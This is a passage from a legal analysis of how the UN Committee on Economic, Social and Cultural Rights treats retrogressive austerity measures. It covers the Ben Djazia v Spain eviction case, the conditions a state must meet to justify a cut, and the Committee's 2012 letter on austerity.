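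How the Committee classifies a measure may matter more than the exact wording of either standard. In the case of López Rodríguez, the Spanish prisoner, it did not treat the cut as retrogressive, and the lack of evidence about his basic needs counted against him. Fifteen months later it described another Spanish measure as retrogressive, and the gaps in the evidence counted against Spain.

### *Ben Djazia and Bellili v Spain*

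According to CESCR's *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2017), Mohamed Ben Djazia began renting a room in a Madrid apartment in 1998. Between 1999 and 2011 he applied for public housing 13 times without success. He married Naouel Bellili in 2009, and they had two children while living in the room. His unemployment benefit ended in June 2012, and the family could no longer pay the rent. The landlady had already told him she would not renew the lease, which expired at the end of August. The family stayed because they had no income and nowhere else to go.

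A Madrid court ordered the family's eviction in May 2013. The court twice asked social services to protect them, but the Committee found no record of a timely response. The eviction took place on 3 October, with help from the municipal police. The family spent ten days in a short-stay shelter and then slept in their car for four days, until an acquaintance took them in for several weeks.

Ben Djazia had been applying to the Madrid Housing Institute, a public body. In 2013 the institute sold 2,935 homes and other properties to a private company for €201 million, saying it needed to balance the budget. Casla and colleagues report that Madrid's regional and local authorities sold about 4,800 properties in total that summer. According to Spain's own figures, the institute received an average of 8,000 applications a year and allocated 260 homes in the city.

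Spain argued that the eviction was a private dispute between a landlady and her tenants. It added that social services had helped the family as far as resources allowed, and that Ben Djazia had made matters worse by not actively looking for work or housing. The couple replied that Spain was attacking his conduct to reverse the burden of proof.

The Committee accepted that the landlady had legitimate reasons for the eviction, that the eviction complied with Spanish law, and that the court had tried to keep the family from becoming homeless. But Spain was responsible for the law that governs private leases, and it had to take reasonable measures to house people whom an eviction would leave homeless. The eviction would therefore violate the right to housing unless Spain convincingly showed that it had taken all reasonable measures, to the maximum of its available resources, and still could not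 house the family. Because the children were about one and three years old, Spain had an even greater duty to justify the outcome.

CESCR concluded that Spain had not done so. Spain complained about Ben Djazia's attitude but did not identify any condition for public housing that he had failed to meet. It mentioned the shortage of homes but did not show, for instance, that it had to refuse the family because its resources were going into a wider housing plan. It said Bellili and the children could have gone to a women's centre and Ben Djazia to a homeless shelter, but did not explain why no option was available that kept the family together.

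Madrid had also sold public housing when it already had far too little. The Committee said that a State may take deliberately retrogressive measures only if it demonstrates that it considered them thoroughly, that the Covenant rights as a whole justify them and that it used all available resources. It called the sale retrogressive and held that Spain had "not convincingly explained" why it was necessary.

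The Committee found that Spain had violated Article 11(1), which covers housing, read both alone and in combination with Article 2(1) and with Article 10(1), on the protection of the family. It required Spain to assess the family's situation and, if they still lacked adequate housing, to provide it after consulting them. Spain also had to compensate them and reimburse their legal costs.

In its general recommendations, the Committee said that tenants should be able to ask a judge to consider the consequences of an eviction, and that social services should coordinate with the courts. The authorities should evict people without means only after genuine consultation and doing everything they can to find them other housing. Spain should also draw up a housing plan for people on low incomes, with resources, deadlines and indicators. The Committee gave Spain six months to respond in writing. It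 did not recommend that Madrid reverse the sale or replace the homes.

Warwick (2018), in *Djazia and Bellili v Spain*, called this the Committee's strongest finding of non-retrogression so far. That may be true, but the violation was the eviction without alternative housing, and the sale was only one of several things Spain had failed to explain. The Committee also did not work through Warwick's five questions. In particular, it did not separately examine whether Madrid had acted deliberately in the stricter sense of wanting to reduce protection.

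The burden of proof still made a large difference. Ben Djazia had been number 432 on a waiting list, and nobody showed that he would have received a home if Madrid had kept the properties. If he had needed to prove that, he would probably have failed on this point. The case also suggests that the State must persuade the Committee, not merely produce evidence. Spain produced evidence about the housing shortage and the help it had given, and the Committee judged its arguments "insufficient". Spain offered so little on the sale, though, that it might have lost even if it had only needed to produce evidence.

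Ben Djazia had never had public housing, so he could not complain that Spain had taken it away from him. The backward step affected the public housing stock as a whole. The opposite problem arises when one person loses a benefit but the country's overall protection does not decline. In "*Five Pensioners*" *v Peru* (2003), as Warwick describes it, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights concluded that it could find that individuals' rights had been violated while rejecting a claim about the general population. He thinks it is unclear whether the Committee could take the same position while also reviewing each country as a whole.

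### Complaints since 2017

*Ben Djazia* may still be the Committee's only decision of this kind. In December 2025, Casla and colleagues gave four examples of international cases on non-retrogression, and it was the only one from this Committee, though their list was not exhaustive. The more recent examples were a 2021 health case against Chile from the Inter-American Court and a 2023 workers' rights case against Italy from the European Committee of Social Rights.

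The Committee receives many complaints, but few lead to a full decision. It had received almost 400 by February 2026, and 182 were still pending, according to UN Geneva. UN Geneva (2025) reports that the Committee adopted decisions on 48 complaints in February 2025 and found violations in three cases, all about housing. A year later, according to UN Geneva, it discontinued 39 of the 42 complaints it dealt with, declared one inadmissible and decided two on their substance, both against Spain.

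People who complain about an eviction may also have little need for the rule on backward steps. Under the reasoning in *Ben Djazia*, a State that leaves an evicted family without alternative housing must already show that it took all reasonable measures to the maximum of its resources. Evidence that the State has also sold public housing strengthens the complaint, but the family could win without it. The rule would matter more in a complaint about a benefit cut that leaves people poorer but not destitute, because the State would not otherwise bear that burden of proof.

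### How often the Committee asks for proof

Complaints rarely raise retrogression, so the Committee mostly examines it when reviewing States' reports. Warwick found that the Committee mentioned retrogression only nine times in its concluding observations in the five years after the 2007–08 financial crisis, even though austerity was severely affecting economic and social rights. The Committee's reporting guidelines do not ask States for any information on retrogression.

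The Committee could still ask about retrogression in its lists of issues, but of the lists Warwick consulted, only those for Spain, Portugal and Greece contained an explicit question. In 2016 the Committee asked Spain how far its austerity measures took account of the requirements in the Committee's 2012 letter on the crisis. It asked Portugal and Greece for a general assessment of the crisis, including a summary of "possible retrogressive policies and measures" and the principles behind them. It did not remind either country that the burden of proof was on the state. Both replied with a general account of their situation and did not address retrogression.

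The Committee's questions often come too late to be of much use. The shortest gap Warwick found between reviews of an OECD country was 5.5 years. After the financial crisis, an average of about five years passed between the start of a country's recession and the Committee's findings. Ireland began making cuts in 2008, but the Committee did not review it until 2015, when a different party led the government. The Committee recommended that Ireland phase out its austerity measures. Campaigners could use that recommendation at home, but people had already lived with the cuts for up to seven years.

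Warwick's figures run to about 2018, and the Committee has had less capacity since then. In September 2025 it reviewed six States and adopted seven lists of issues (UN Geneva, 2025). In February 2026 it reviewed four States and adopted four lists. Four more reviews, of Austria, Eswatini, Mexico and Pakistan, were due in November, according to the United Nations' *80th session of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*.

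One member told a meeting of States in February 2026 that 70 countries needed to appear before the Committee. Reviewing them all at eight a year would take almost nine years. About 40 reports were waiting for review and 49 were overdue. When a report is overdue, the Committee does not have the government's own account to question. At the same meeting, the Committee's chair, Preeti Saran, warned that public spending on health care, education, housing, food security and social protection was declining.

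The Committee can ask earlier under the simplified reporting procedure, in which it first sends a State a tailored list of questions and the State writes its report in response. But preparing the questions takes research, and the Committee has not used the procedure widely because it lacks the budget.

In a complaint, the Committee has to decide for one side or the other, so Spain's failure to explain the sale in Madrid counted against it. When the Committee reviews a State's report, it does not have to rule on any particular cut. If the State leaves out its reasons and the Committee spends its few hours on other subjects, the presumption has no effect. Warwick concludes that States should bear the risk of losing when proof is lacking, but that in practice this risk has fallen on individuals and civil society. Campaign groups have to assemble the evidence before the Committee will raise the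 question.

A burden of proof may still have some effect without a hearing, if ministers expect to be asked for their reasons one day. At present they have little cause to expect this. The Committee could change that with fairly little effort by using every list of issues to ask the State to identify and justify any backward steps since its last review. If the State did not answer, the Committee could record in its concluding observations that the State had not justified the measures. This would matter most for the 142 parties to the Covenant that have not joined the Optional Protocol, because nobody can bring a complaint against them.

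## The conditions a State must meet to justify a backward step

UN bodies have published several lists of what a State must show to justify a backward step. CESCR set out six factors in paragraph 42 of General Comment No. 19, which applies to social security. The *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) lists six criteria for austerity measures, whichever right they affect. The High Commissioner relied heavily on CESCR's earlier texts, but the two lists differ in several places.

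| | General Comment No. 19 (2008) | High Commissioner's report (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the measure | "Reasonable justification", and justification by all the Covenant rights together | A "compelling State interest", assessed by all the Covenant rights together |
| Resources | Full use of the maximum available | The same, as part of the compelling interest |
| Alternatives | Comprehensively examined | Exhausted, including less restrictive ones |
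| Discrimination | None, direct or indirect | None, direct or indirect |
| Minimum core | Whether anyone loses the essential minimum | Protected at all times |
| Participation | Affected groups help to examine the measure and the alternatives | Affected groups and individuals take part in the decision |
| Independent national review | Listed | Not listed |
| Lasting harm and acquired rights | Listed | Not listed |
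| Necessity, proportionality and temporariness | Not listed | Listed |

In an invented example, a State cuts its unemployment benefit from 600 to 540 a month to save 200 million a year, and the finance minister says the deficit must come down. About 278,000 claimants each lose 720 a year. A change to the tax rules would raise 250 million a year, but nobody in the government studied it.

### Why savings alone are not enough

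Under both lists, the State must justify the cut by reference to the Covenant rights as a whole, so it may restrict one right to protect another. The High Commissioner concluded that a State cannot simply cite fiscal discipline or savings, but must show why the measure was necessary to protect the rights as a whole. The minister in the example has mentioned only the deficit, so the cut fails this condition.

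Spain failed similarly in *Ben Djazia*, where Madrid had sold public housing to balance a budget. The Committee objected that Spain had not explained how the sale was "the most adequate" way to guarantee Covenant rights, in a passage of the decision quoted by ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups.

The minister could try to repair the defence by announcing that the 200 million will pay for clinics. But money is interchangeable, so if the same budget also pays for a motorway, a critic can say just as truthfully that the cut funds the motorway. Better evidence would be a budget document from before the decision, showing what the government would have given up if it had not cut the benefit. The defence is serious if the government would have closed clinics, but if it would have postponed the motorway, the cut did little for anyone's Covenant rights.

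The High Commissioner defined "compelling State interest" with the Committee's formula about all the Covenant rights. This brings the standard closer to "reasonable justification", although it sounds much harder to satisfy. The High Commissioner also added two restrictions. A State can justify austerity only when factors beyond its control have reduced its resources. It may then reduce benefits for better-off people to maintain what more vulnerable people already have.

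Whether a shortage was beyond a State's control is often debatable. According to the same report, European countries spent €4.5 trillion rescuing their financial industries between 2008 and 2011, which added to the deficits that austerity was supposed to reduce. Governments chose to carry out the rescues, though they feared major banks would otherwise collapse. A government that had created its own shortage by cutting taxes for high earners would have a much weaker case.

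The UN Human Rights Council's *Guiding principles on human rights impact assessments of economic reforms* (2018), which the independent expert Juan Pablo Bohoslavsky drafted, contain a later list of nine conditions. He dropped the requirement of a compelling interest and required that the measure be legitimate, "with the ultimate aim of protecting the totality of human rights". Because that includes rights outside the Covenant, a government that cut a benefit to keep its criminal courts running could cite the right to a fair trial under the 2018 wording, but not under the 2008 or 2013 wording.

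### Equality and debt as reasons for a cut

In *Public Budget Analysis for the Realization of Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, De Schutter says he thinks the Committee has left open whether a State may take a backward step to achieve greater equality, and whether it may do so to benefit later generations, for example by reducing the public debt.

Suppose a government trims the largest State pensions and uses the money to introduce its first disability benefit. This should satisfy the Committee's formula if the pensioners remain comfortable and the money reaches disabled people. The Covenant requires equality, which the Committee interprets in *Tax policy and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (2025) as a duty to address socioeconomic and gender inequalities. But the reform would fail the High Commissioner's version because the State's resources have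 not shrunk and the money creates a benefit instead of maintaining one.

The Committee's wording is better suited to this case. The High Commissioner was writing about austerity and probably did not mean to forbid redistribution in ordinary times. De Schutter sees a bias in these rules towards preserving existing entitlements, which courts find easier to protect than to redistribute. A literal reading of the 2013 report would make that bias worse.

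Equality is a poor reason for a cut that helps nobody. If a State pays a pension to widows but not to widowers, abolishing it treats the two groups equally, but widows become poorer and widowers gain nothing. Even if the money saved by a pension cut goes to other people, the government should explain why pensioners must pay for this when workers on the same income do not. It may have a good answer, but it would need to have compared the cut with a tax on everyone at that income level.

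CESCR has given governments some support on debt. General Comment No. 19 requires benefit schemes to be sustainable so that "present and future generations" can enjoy the right to social security, and it lists failure to keep State pension schemes financially sustainable as an example of a violation. A government that raises the pension age because the fund will otherwise run out in fifteen years can therefore appeal to the same right it is restricting.

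The argument is weaker for general public debt, which is less directly connected to anyone's rights. In *Public debt, austerity measures and the International Covenant* (2016), the Committee acknowledged that programmes to reduce deficits "may be necessary" for realizing economic and social rights. A State would still have to show that its own cut was necessary for that purpose.

Suppose the invented State left the benefit at 600 and borrowed 200 million a year at 4 per cent interest. Each year of borrowing would add 8 million to the annual interest bill, which would reach 80 million after ten years, even without borrowing to pay the interest. To justify the cut, the government would have to explain how much the interest would reduce future health care or education, and why this outweighs the loss of 60 a month now. It would also have to count the harm the cut does to claimants' children,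 who also belong to the next generation.

A cut may not reduce the debt as planned, either. The High Commissioner cites a 2012 finding by the International Labour Organization that growth and employment kept deteriorating in States that pursued austerity. This does not prove that austerity was the cause, because States in the deepest trouble were also the most likely to adopt it. In the invented example, the argument from debt fails because the tax change would have reduced borrowing by 50 million more than the cut.

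### Taxes the State did not raise

The State must also have made full use of its maximum available resources, including money it could have raised. The measures in the UN Human Rights Council's 2018 principles include acting against tax evasion, taxing multinational companies and the richest people, collecting taxes more efficiently and moving money from other parts of the budget.

The Committee went further in its 2025 statement on tax. As an example of a policy that hampers the realization of rights, it gave low personal and corporate income taxes in a country that does not adequately address high income inequality. It also said that States should assess the effects of their existing and proposed taxes. The assessment should cover the ratio of tax to national income, the revenue from income and consumption taxes, the burden on different groups, and the benefits and impact of exemptions.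 A State could use such an assessment to show that it had little left to raise. It would show much less by only announcing a campaign against tax evasion and assuming an optimistic yield.

The limits of this condition are unclear. Almost every State could raise a little more tax, so on a strict reading almost no State could justify a cut. In *Taxation and Human Rights*, Baker (2025) criticizes the Committee's statement for its one-size-fits-all approach and calls for guidance that balances economic efficiency with human rights aims. A workable version of the condition would require the State to explain why each realistic tax option would do more harm than the cut. A paper on public budgets from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, similarly recommends considering how a State raises money together with how it spends it, and relating both to outcomes.

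In the example, the unused 250 million is more than the whole saving, so the State fails this condition unless it had a good reason to avoid the tax. It might have one if the change would add value added tax to food, because unemployed people would pay part of it and the Committee warns that consumption taxes can hurt low-income and single-parent households. The government could not use that defence if the change would end a tax relief on second homes.

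### Study of the alternatives

CESCR requires "the most careful consideration of all alternatives" before the State introduces the measure. The High Commissioner listed the "exhaustion" of alternatives, which sounds stricter, because a State could consider an alternative and still prefer the cut, but would have to try it or rule it out to exhaust it. However, the 2013 report explains this criterion as careful consideration, with changes in tax policy as an example of what to consider, so the practical difference may be small.

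A State cannot study every possible budget, but a sensible minimum would be to examine the main tax options, savings of a similar size elsewhere, a smaller cut, and any serious proposal from parliament or the people affected. The ministry should be able to produce dated papers showing what each option would raise or save, how it would affect household incomes, and why ministers rejected it.

Officials can also produce a long study that compares the chosen cut only with deeper ones. If the hypothetical ministry had compared a benefit of 540 only with benefits of 500 and 450, it would have examined alternatives without finding out whether it needed to cut at all.

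The State in the example most clearly fails this condition, because nobody studied the tax change. The State did not have to adopt the change. If officials had found good evidence that companies would move their profits abroad, so that the change would raise only 50 million instead of the expected 250 million, they would have given this alternative proper consideration.

But a careful study does not excuse a State from using its resources. Suppose the ministry had confirmed that the tax change would raise 250 million, but ministers had rejected it because the governing party's donors disliked it. The State would have considered the alternative but still failed to make full use of its resources.

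### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lowering the benefit for women only would be direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage. CESCR prohibits discrimination that has "the intention or effect" of impairing equal enjoyment of social security, so a State cannot defend itself just by showing that it meant no harm.

The invented cut takes 60 a month from every claimant, so people lose more the longer they are unemployed. Somebody who finds work after three months loses 180, while somebody unemployed for two years loses 1,440. If disabled people or older workers take longer to find jobs, they will lose more from a cut that looks neutral. A ministry that reports only the average loss per claimant cannot tell whether this is happening. It needs separate figures for each group before it decides, and the invented government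 has none.

The ministry should also look at other decisions that have affected the same people. The worst damage usually comes from several decisions that hit the same groups, according to the UN Human Rights Council's principles. If the State has recently raised public housing rents and charges for medicines, a loss of 60 may be much more serious for disabled claimants than it looks on its own. According to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *ICESCR concluding observations 2016, paragraph 19*, the Committee recommended that the United Kingdom assess how its austerity policies since 2010 had affected people's rights, particularly those of women, children and disabled people.

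It is uncertain how far the ban on discrimination covers poverty itself. In its 2016 statement, the Committee observed that benefit cuts, job cuts and minimum wage freezes disproportionately affect low-income families and the least qualified workers, "potentially" resulting in discrimination on grounds of social origin or property. But nearly every cut to a benefit for poor people affects them most. If that alone were discrimination, a State could hardly ever justify such a cut, and the other conditions would rarely matter. It makes more sense to require the State to explain the effect on poor people, and to look for discrimination in how it treats different groups of claimants.

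### The essential minimum and acquired rights

CESCR lists three kinds of harm in one item of paragraph 42: a sustained impact on the right to social security, an unreasonable impact on acquired rights, and loss of access to the minimum essential level. The essential level covers the food, health care, housing and education that the Committee named in General Comment No. 3, plus water and sanitation. The Committee examines whether "an individual or group" has lost access to it. In 1990 it referred to a significant number of people, so under the later wording a State might struggle to justify a measure that deprives even a single household.

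Suppose that in the invented State these essentials cost a single adult 500 a month and a parent with one child 580. The single adult still has enough at 540. The parent had enough at 600 but is now 40 short, so the State fails this condition unless another benefit fills the gap.

A government that did the calculation only for single adults would appear to have protected the minimum. It could also decide on the cut first and then set the official minimum at 540. The evidence would be more convincing if somebody outside the ministry had drawn up a costed list of essentials for each type of household beforehand. The High Commissioner suggests that States establish a "social protection floor" guaranteeing basic services, shelter, food and health care. If the invented State already had one, the parent could claim the missing 40 from it.

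Acquired rights are rights people have already earned, for instance by paying contributions. The Committee requires a reasonable relationship between earnings, contributions and the benefit. If the unemployment benefit in the example is an insurance benefit, a worker who has paid for twenty years towards a benefit of 600 has a stronger complaint than one who starts paying next year. The State could protect the first worker by phasing in the lower rate, but it would then save less than 200 million in the early years.

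### Participation of the people affected

The text of the Covenant does not mention participation in budget decisions, but De Schutter derives it from the right of peoples to self-determination. CESCR wants affected groups to take part in examining both the measure and the alternatives, and the High Commissioner adds that people must be able to influence the decision. Neither gives them a veto. A veto would make most cuts impossible, because few people would agree to lose money.

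To meet this condition, a government should publish its options and their costs before it decides, then show what it changed in response to comments or explain why it changed nothing. It does not meet the condition if it collects comments online for two weeks after the cabinet has decided, or if it asks unemployed people only how to word the letters announcing the cut.

Suppose the invented government held a three-month consultation on the cut before deciding. It would still not have fully met the condition, because it had not studied the tax change and so could not ask people to compare the two. Claimants might have suggested the tax change themselves, which is a practical reason to consult them early.

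In a banking crisis, a government may have only a few days to act. It could consult people soon afterwards and revise the measure, but by then officials will have built the savings into their plans and will be reluctant to give them up.

### Independent national review

CESCR examines whether there was an independent review of the measures at the national level. It did not specify who should carry out the review or whether it should happen before the cut takes effect. A court, an audit office, an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee could all qualify if ministers do not control the result.

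The High Commissioner left this condition out in 2013 without explaining why. The UN Human Rights Council's 2018 list includes "meaningful review and accountability procedures", such as human rights impact assessments, which are studies of how a policy will affect people's rights. These assessments are useful, but one that the finance ministry writes itself is not an independent review.

An independent review can also be too narrow. Suppose the audit office in the example confirms that the cut will save 200 million, but nobody asked it to look at the tax change or at what happens to the parent with one child. The reviewer needs a mandate that covers people's rights, and access to the ministry's papers.

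### Which conditions are absolute

The 2013 and 2018 lists require the State to satisfy every condition. In 2008 CESCR said only that it would "look carefully at" its six factors, which suggests that it weighs them against each other. Warwick finds that the Committee does not do this for cuts that infringe the core or for inequality between women and men. It takes what he calls a "strict liability" approach to both, without the flexibility it allows for other backward steps.

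Even the core obligations in General Comment No. 19 are not quite absolute, because a State may still plead lack of resources. The Comment's list of violations also mistakenly cites paragraph 42 for the core obligations, which are in paragraph 59. Read literally, the citation would make participation and independent review core obligations, which the Committee is very unlikely to have intended.

The Committee's 2016 statement is clearer. The Committee said that backward steps affecting any Covenant right should not result in discrimination or affect the minimum core. It mentioned participation and independent review only when it repeated the six factors for social security. This supports treating discrimination and the minimum core as limits, and participation, review and acquired rights as factors to weigh. A hurried consultation would then count against a State but would not by itself make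 a cut unjustified, and even an excellent consultation could not justify a cut that left people hungry.

The State must always show that it used its resources fully, considered the alternatives carefully and can justify the backward step in light of all the Covenant rights. It cannot trade away any of these requirements, but whether it has done enough to meet them is a matter of degree.

The invented government could start again and repair some of its failures. If a proper study confirmed that the tax change would raise 250 million without hurting poor households, the cut would still be unjustified, even with consultation and review. If the study showed that the change would raise only 50 million, the State would still need to save 150 million. It might then justify lowering the benefit to 555, though not to 540, provided the saving protected other Covenant rights and the State had no better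 option. The parent with one child would still be 25 a month short of the essential minimum, and the State would have to make up the difference.

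## Necessity, temporariness and the 2012 letter on austerity

The list in General Comment No. 19 does not include three of the High Commissioner's conditions, that a measure be necessary, proportionate and temporary. These come from a letter that Ariranga Pillay, the Committee's chair, sent to all States parties on 16 May 2012.

The Committee questioned Spain about its austerity programme on 7 and 8 May and adopted its findings on 18 May, two days after the letter (*Concluding observations of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* on Spain, 2012). The advocacy group CESR, which had campaigned around the review, describes the letter as one of its results. Warwick (2016) points out in *Socio-economic rights during economic crises* that the letter came about four and a half years after the crisis began.

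Pillay accepted that austerity decisions are difficult, that States have a margin of appreciation, and that "some adjustments" in carrying out Covenant rights are "at times inevitable". He then set four requirements for any such change:

1. It must be temporary and cover "only the period of crisis".
2. It must be necessary and proportionate, "in the sense that" any other policy, or doing nothing, "would be more detrimental" to economic, social and cultural rights.
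3. It must not discriminate. It must also include "all possible measures, including tax measures", to support social transfers that reduce growing inequalities and keep disadvantaged people from bearing a disproportionate share of the harm.
4. It must identify the minimum core of the rights, or a social protection floor of the kind developed by the International Labour Organization, and protect it at all times.

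The letter's legal weight is doubtful. Warwick knew of only one other open letter from the Committee, and no other UN treaty committee regularly writes them. He reports a suggestion that the letter may not even be soft law, which is non-binding guidance that carries some authority. Even so, when the Committee examined the next 54 States, it reminded ten of them of the letter or repeated its wording.

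### Two readings of the necessity requirement

On a strict reading of the second requirement, a State must choose the policy that does the least harm to Covenant rights. The invented State that cut its unemployment benefit to save 200 million would fail this requirement if the tax change it never studied could have raised the money with less harm. On a loose reading, the government need only respond proportionately to the crisis, with due regard for people's rights. A finance minister facing a large deficit could then argue that cutting the benefit by a tenth was moderate, even though the tax change was available.

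Warwick finds the loose reading more plausible. He argues that the strict reading makes the words "necessary and proportionate" redundant, because it simply requires the State to pick the least harmful option. He adds that the Committee shortened the requirement to "necessary and proportionate" in its findings on Iceland later in 2012, and that Pillay was concerned throughout the letter with balancing rights against economic conditions.

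These reasons are not very strong. "In the sense that" normally introduces a definition, and the Committee did not withdraw the definition by leaving it out of one set of findings. Later documents also support the strict reading. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights adopted the comparison with other policies in 2013, and the Committee repeated it in its 2016 statement on public debt, a few months after Warwick's article appeared.

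In the guiding principles that Juan Pablo Bohoslavsky presented to the UN Human Rights Council in 2019, necessity and proportionality are separate conditions, which removes the overlap that concerned Warwick. A measure is necessary if the alternatives would do more harm to economic, social and cultural rights. It is proportionate if it does not unduly restrict human rights and its costs do not outweigh its benefits.

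Keeping necessity and proportionality separate also helps when a measure harms a few people badly and benefits many people slightly. Suppose a government abolishes a benefit for 10,000 severely disabled people and uses the money to shorten hospital waiting times slightly for millions. An official who added up all the effects might conclude that every alternative was worse for people's rights overall. An assessor could still object, under the proportionality condition, that the 10,000 had lost too much.

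Warwick has a good objection to the loose reading. That reading lets a large enough economic benefit override rights, but nobody can reliably measure the economic benefit of a single cut. The Committee would therefore have to rely on the government's rhetoric, such as the slogan "There Is No Alternative". Under the strict reading, a government can still cite economic facts, but it has to explain how they affect people's rights. For example, if it could no longer borrow and would otherwise have to stop paying pensions, it would have a serious reason to cut something else.

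However, the strict reading would be difficult to apply, because officials would have to predict the effects of every possible policy and compare harm to education with harm to health. It is also hard to reconcile with the margin of appreciation that Pillay acknowledged in the same letter. A workable version would require the State to show that no realistic alternative would clearly have done less harm.

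### Everyday rule or emergency exception

Treaties allow States to restrict rights in two main ways. A limitation can apply at any time, and Article 4 of the Covenant on economic and social rights permits limitations. A derogation suspends a duty during a public emergency. The civil and political covenant allows derogations, but the Covenant on economic and social rights has no derogation clause, and Warwick notes that its drafters never specifically discussed one.

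Legal scholars disagree about how law should deal with emergencies. Under the "business as usual" model, the ordinary rules are flexible enough to keep applying. Under the "accommodation" model, the law relaxes or suspends some rules until the emergency is over. Supporters of accommodation think governments in serious trouble will ignore inflexible rules. Opponents reply that crisis measures will be rarer and milder if governments must always justify those measures by normal standards.

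Warwick takes no side in the general debate but argues that the Covenant follows the first model and that Pillay's letter moved the Committee to the second. General Comment No. 19 applies the same test in a boom and a recession. Warwick sees the structure of a derogation clause in the letter, which permits necessary and proportionate measures during a temporary crisis but requires a few protections to remain intact. States would then have two sources of flexibility, because progressive realization already allows for scarce resources.

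His argument starts from the Covenant's lack of a derogation clause, and he is right that it has none. The Committee had also maintained that these rights matter more in an emergency. According to ESIL's *The Problematic Use of Human Rights Discourse in the Greek Crisis Debate*, UN experts similarly held during the Greek debt crisis that foreign debt could not excuse derogation from the Covenant. But a derogation makes lawful what would otherwise be a breach, and Pillay did not offer States one. He wrote that they "should not act in breach of their obligations". He was describing when a backward step is not a breach, as the Committee had done since 1990, so the letter resembles a derogation clause mainly in form.

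Warwick also argues that only two of the four requirements are specific to backward steps, since States must always avoid discrimination and protect the minimum core. This is broadly correct, but his quotation of the third requirement omits its second half, on using taxes to pay for social transfers. A general ban on discrimination does not obviously oblige a government to do this during a recession. Pillay's fourth requirement also went further than General Comment No. 19, because the core had to be protected "at all times", with no exception mentioned for lack of resources.

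Pillay's letter left out the older test's requirements of participation, independent review and the State's burden of proof, but it did not withdraw them. The most serious charge against the letter is that it replaced that test, and a finance ministry that read only the letter might have thought it could skip the missing requirements. But a chair's letter would be an unusual way to repeal a general comment, and the Committee's findings on Spain that same week do not suggest a retreat either. According to CESR, the Committee recommended that all austerity measures be temporary and proportional and maintain the current level of protection. Taken literally, maintaining that level would rule out backward steps altogether.

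*Ben Djazia*, the 2017 case about public housing in Madrid, largely settled the matter. The Committee first applied its ordinary test for backward steps, then added that in a severe crisis all budget changes affecting policies must be "temporary, necessary, proportional and non-discriminatory". The crisis conditions therefore apply in addition to the ordinary ones. Warwick's fear was reasonable when he wrote, but the Committee did not do what he expected.

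Warwick's stronger objection is that nobody knows who declares a crisis or when it ends. Pillay referred only to "economic and financial crises and a lack of growth", and slow growth can last for decades. Before 2012 the Committee seems to have expressly called only three situations emergencies, concerning water, housing and malnutrition in prisons, and it had not explained how it identified them. Warwick asks whether the Committee would send another letter to announce that the crisis was over, and whether the crisis ends before its effects do. The second question matters because an economy may start growing years before unemployment returns to its old level.

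If the crisis conditions apply in addition to the ordinary test, a vague start date does less damage, because a government gains nothing by declaring a crisis. A vague end date is still a problem because a government can keep a temporary cut for as long as it can describe the economy as weak.

There is a good case for the letter. The six factors in General Comment No. 19 apply to social security and include no time limit. Pillay's letter covered all the Covenant rights, set a time limit, and reached every government at once while many were still making cuts. The Committee's ordinary reviews would have taken years. CESR called the letter an unusual step and read it as guidance that governments should consider tax reform and provide for the minimum core. A campaigner fighting a health budget cut in 2012 was probably better off with the letter.

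### Why a short cut may be easier to justify

Warwick objects that being temporary does not make a violation acceptable. He warns of a "law of averages" for human rights, in which good years would presumably make up for bad ones.

Under the letter, a State cannot justify a cut just by keeping it short, so this objection is not decisive. The cut must also meet the other three requirements, and the time limit restricts a measure that already has a justification. Somebody who loses 100 a month loses 2,400 in two years and 12,000 in ten, so ending the cut early prevents most of the loss. The justification may also expire. If a government cuts a benefit because its tax revenue has collapsed, it no longer has that reason once the revenue recovers.

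Temporary cuts to services can cause lasting harm. A patient who goes without cancer treatment for six months may die, and a child who misses two years of school may never catch up, even if the government later restores the service. Bohoslavsky addressed this in his UN Human Rights Council principles by requiring that backward steps be temporary "in nature and effect".

The words "and effect" also matter for less dramatic measures. Suppose a government freezes a benefit of 600 for three years while prices rise by 2 per cent a year, and then resumes annual increases in line with inflation. Without the freeze, the benefit would have reached about 637. The freeze was temporary, but its effect is permanent unless the government makes a catch-up increase, because claimants continue to receive almost 6 per cent less than they would have done.

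A government can also prolong a cut by renewing it, as Portugal did from year to year with its public-sector pay cuts. Each budget lasts only twelve months, so each cut looks temporary on its own. An assessor should measure the duration from the first cut, and the State should have to justify each renewal with current evidence. Bohoslavsky recognized that budget consolidation can last many years, and he wanted impact assessments to cover cumulative effects.

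Annual renewal has one advantage over a permanent cut that the government promises to reverse later. If the law provides that the cut expires on 31 December, the old benefit returns unless parliament votes to renew the cut. With a permanent cut, people have to persuade the government to act before they get anything back. Even so, parliament may renew a cut out of habit, and the government will already have built the savings into its next budget.

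A cut may also end before anyone outside the country examines it. Warwick argued in 2019 that the letter had made this problem worse. The Committee has little reason to use its few hours with a State on measures that have ended, and it is likely to class them as temporary for that reason. Yet reviews are so far apart that such a cut could have lasted most of a decade. The Committee could avoid this by asking how long the government originally expected the cut to last, and what it did when that period ended.

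Some measures cannot be temporary. When Madrid sold public housing, it gave up homes that it could replace only by buying or building others. Under the conditions in *Ben Djazia*, the Committee could have condemned the sale for that reason alone. It relied instead on Spain's failure to explain why the sale was necessary, and did not discuss how long the loss would last. This suggests that temporariness matters less in practice than the State's reasons.

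### What happened to the time limit

UN experts soon combined the letter's criteria with the older factors. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, the UN expert on water and sanitation listed necessity and proportionality alongside participation and independent review. Under that list, backward steps should always be "temporary and short term in nature", and those taken in a crisis should end when the crisis does. This went beyond Pillay's letter, which was about economic downturns.

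The Committee returned to the subject in its 2016 statement on public debt. Olivier De Schutter, then a member, explained that the statement followed reviews of Ireland and Greece and discussions about heavily indebted Lebanon. The statement mainly concerns loans with conditions. Under it, borrowing and lending States should assess how the conditions will affect people's rights before agreeing to the loan, and a State violates the Covenant if it accepts conditions that require an unjustifiable backward step.

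In the statement, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights kept most of Pillay's requirements but changed the time limit. It dropped the reference to the period of crisis and said instead that backward steps should "remain in place only insofar as they are necessary".

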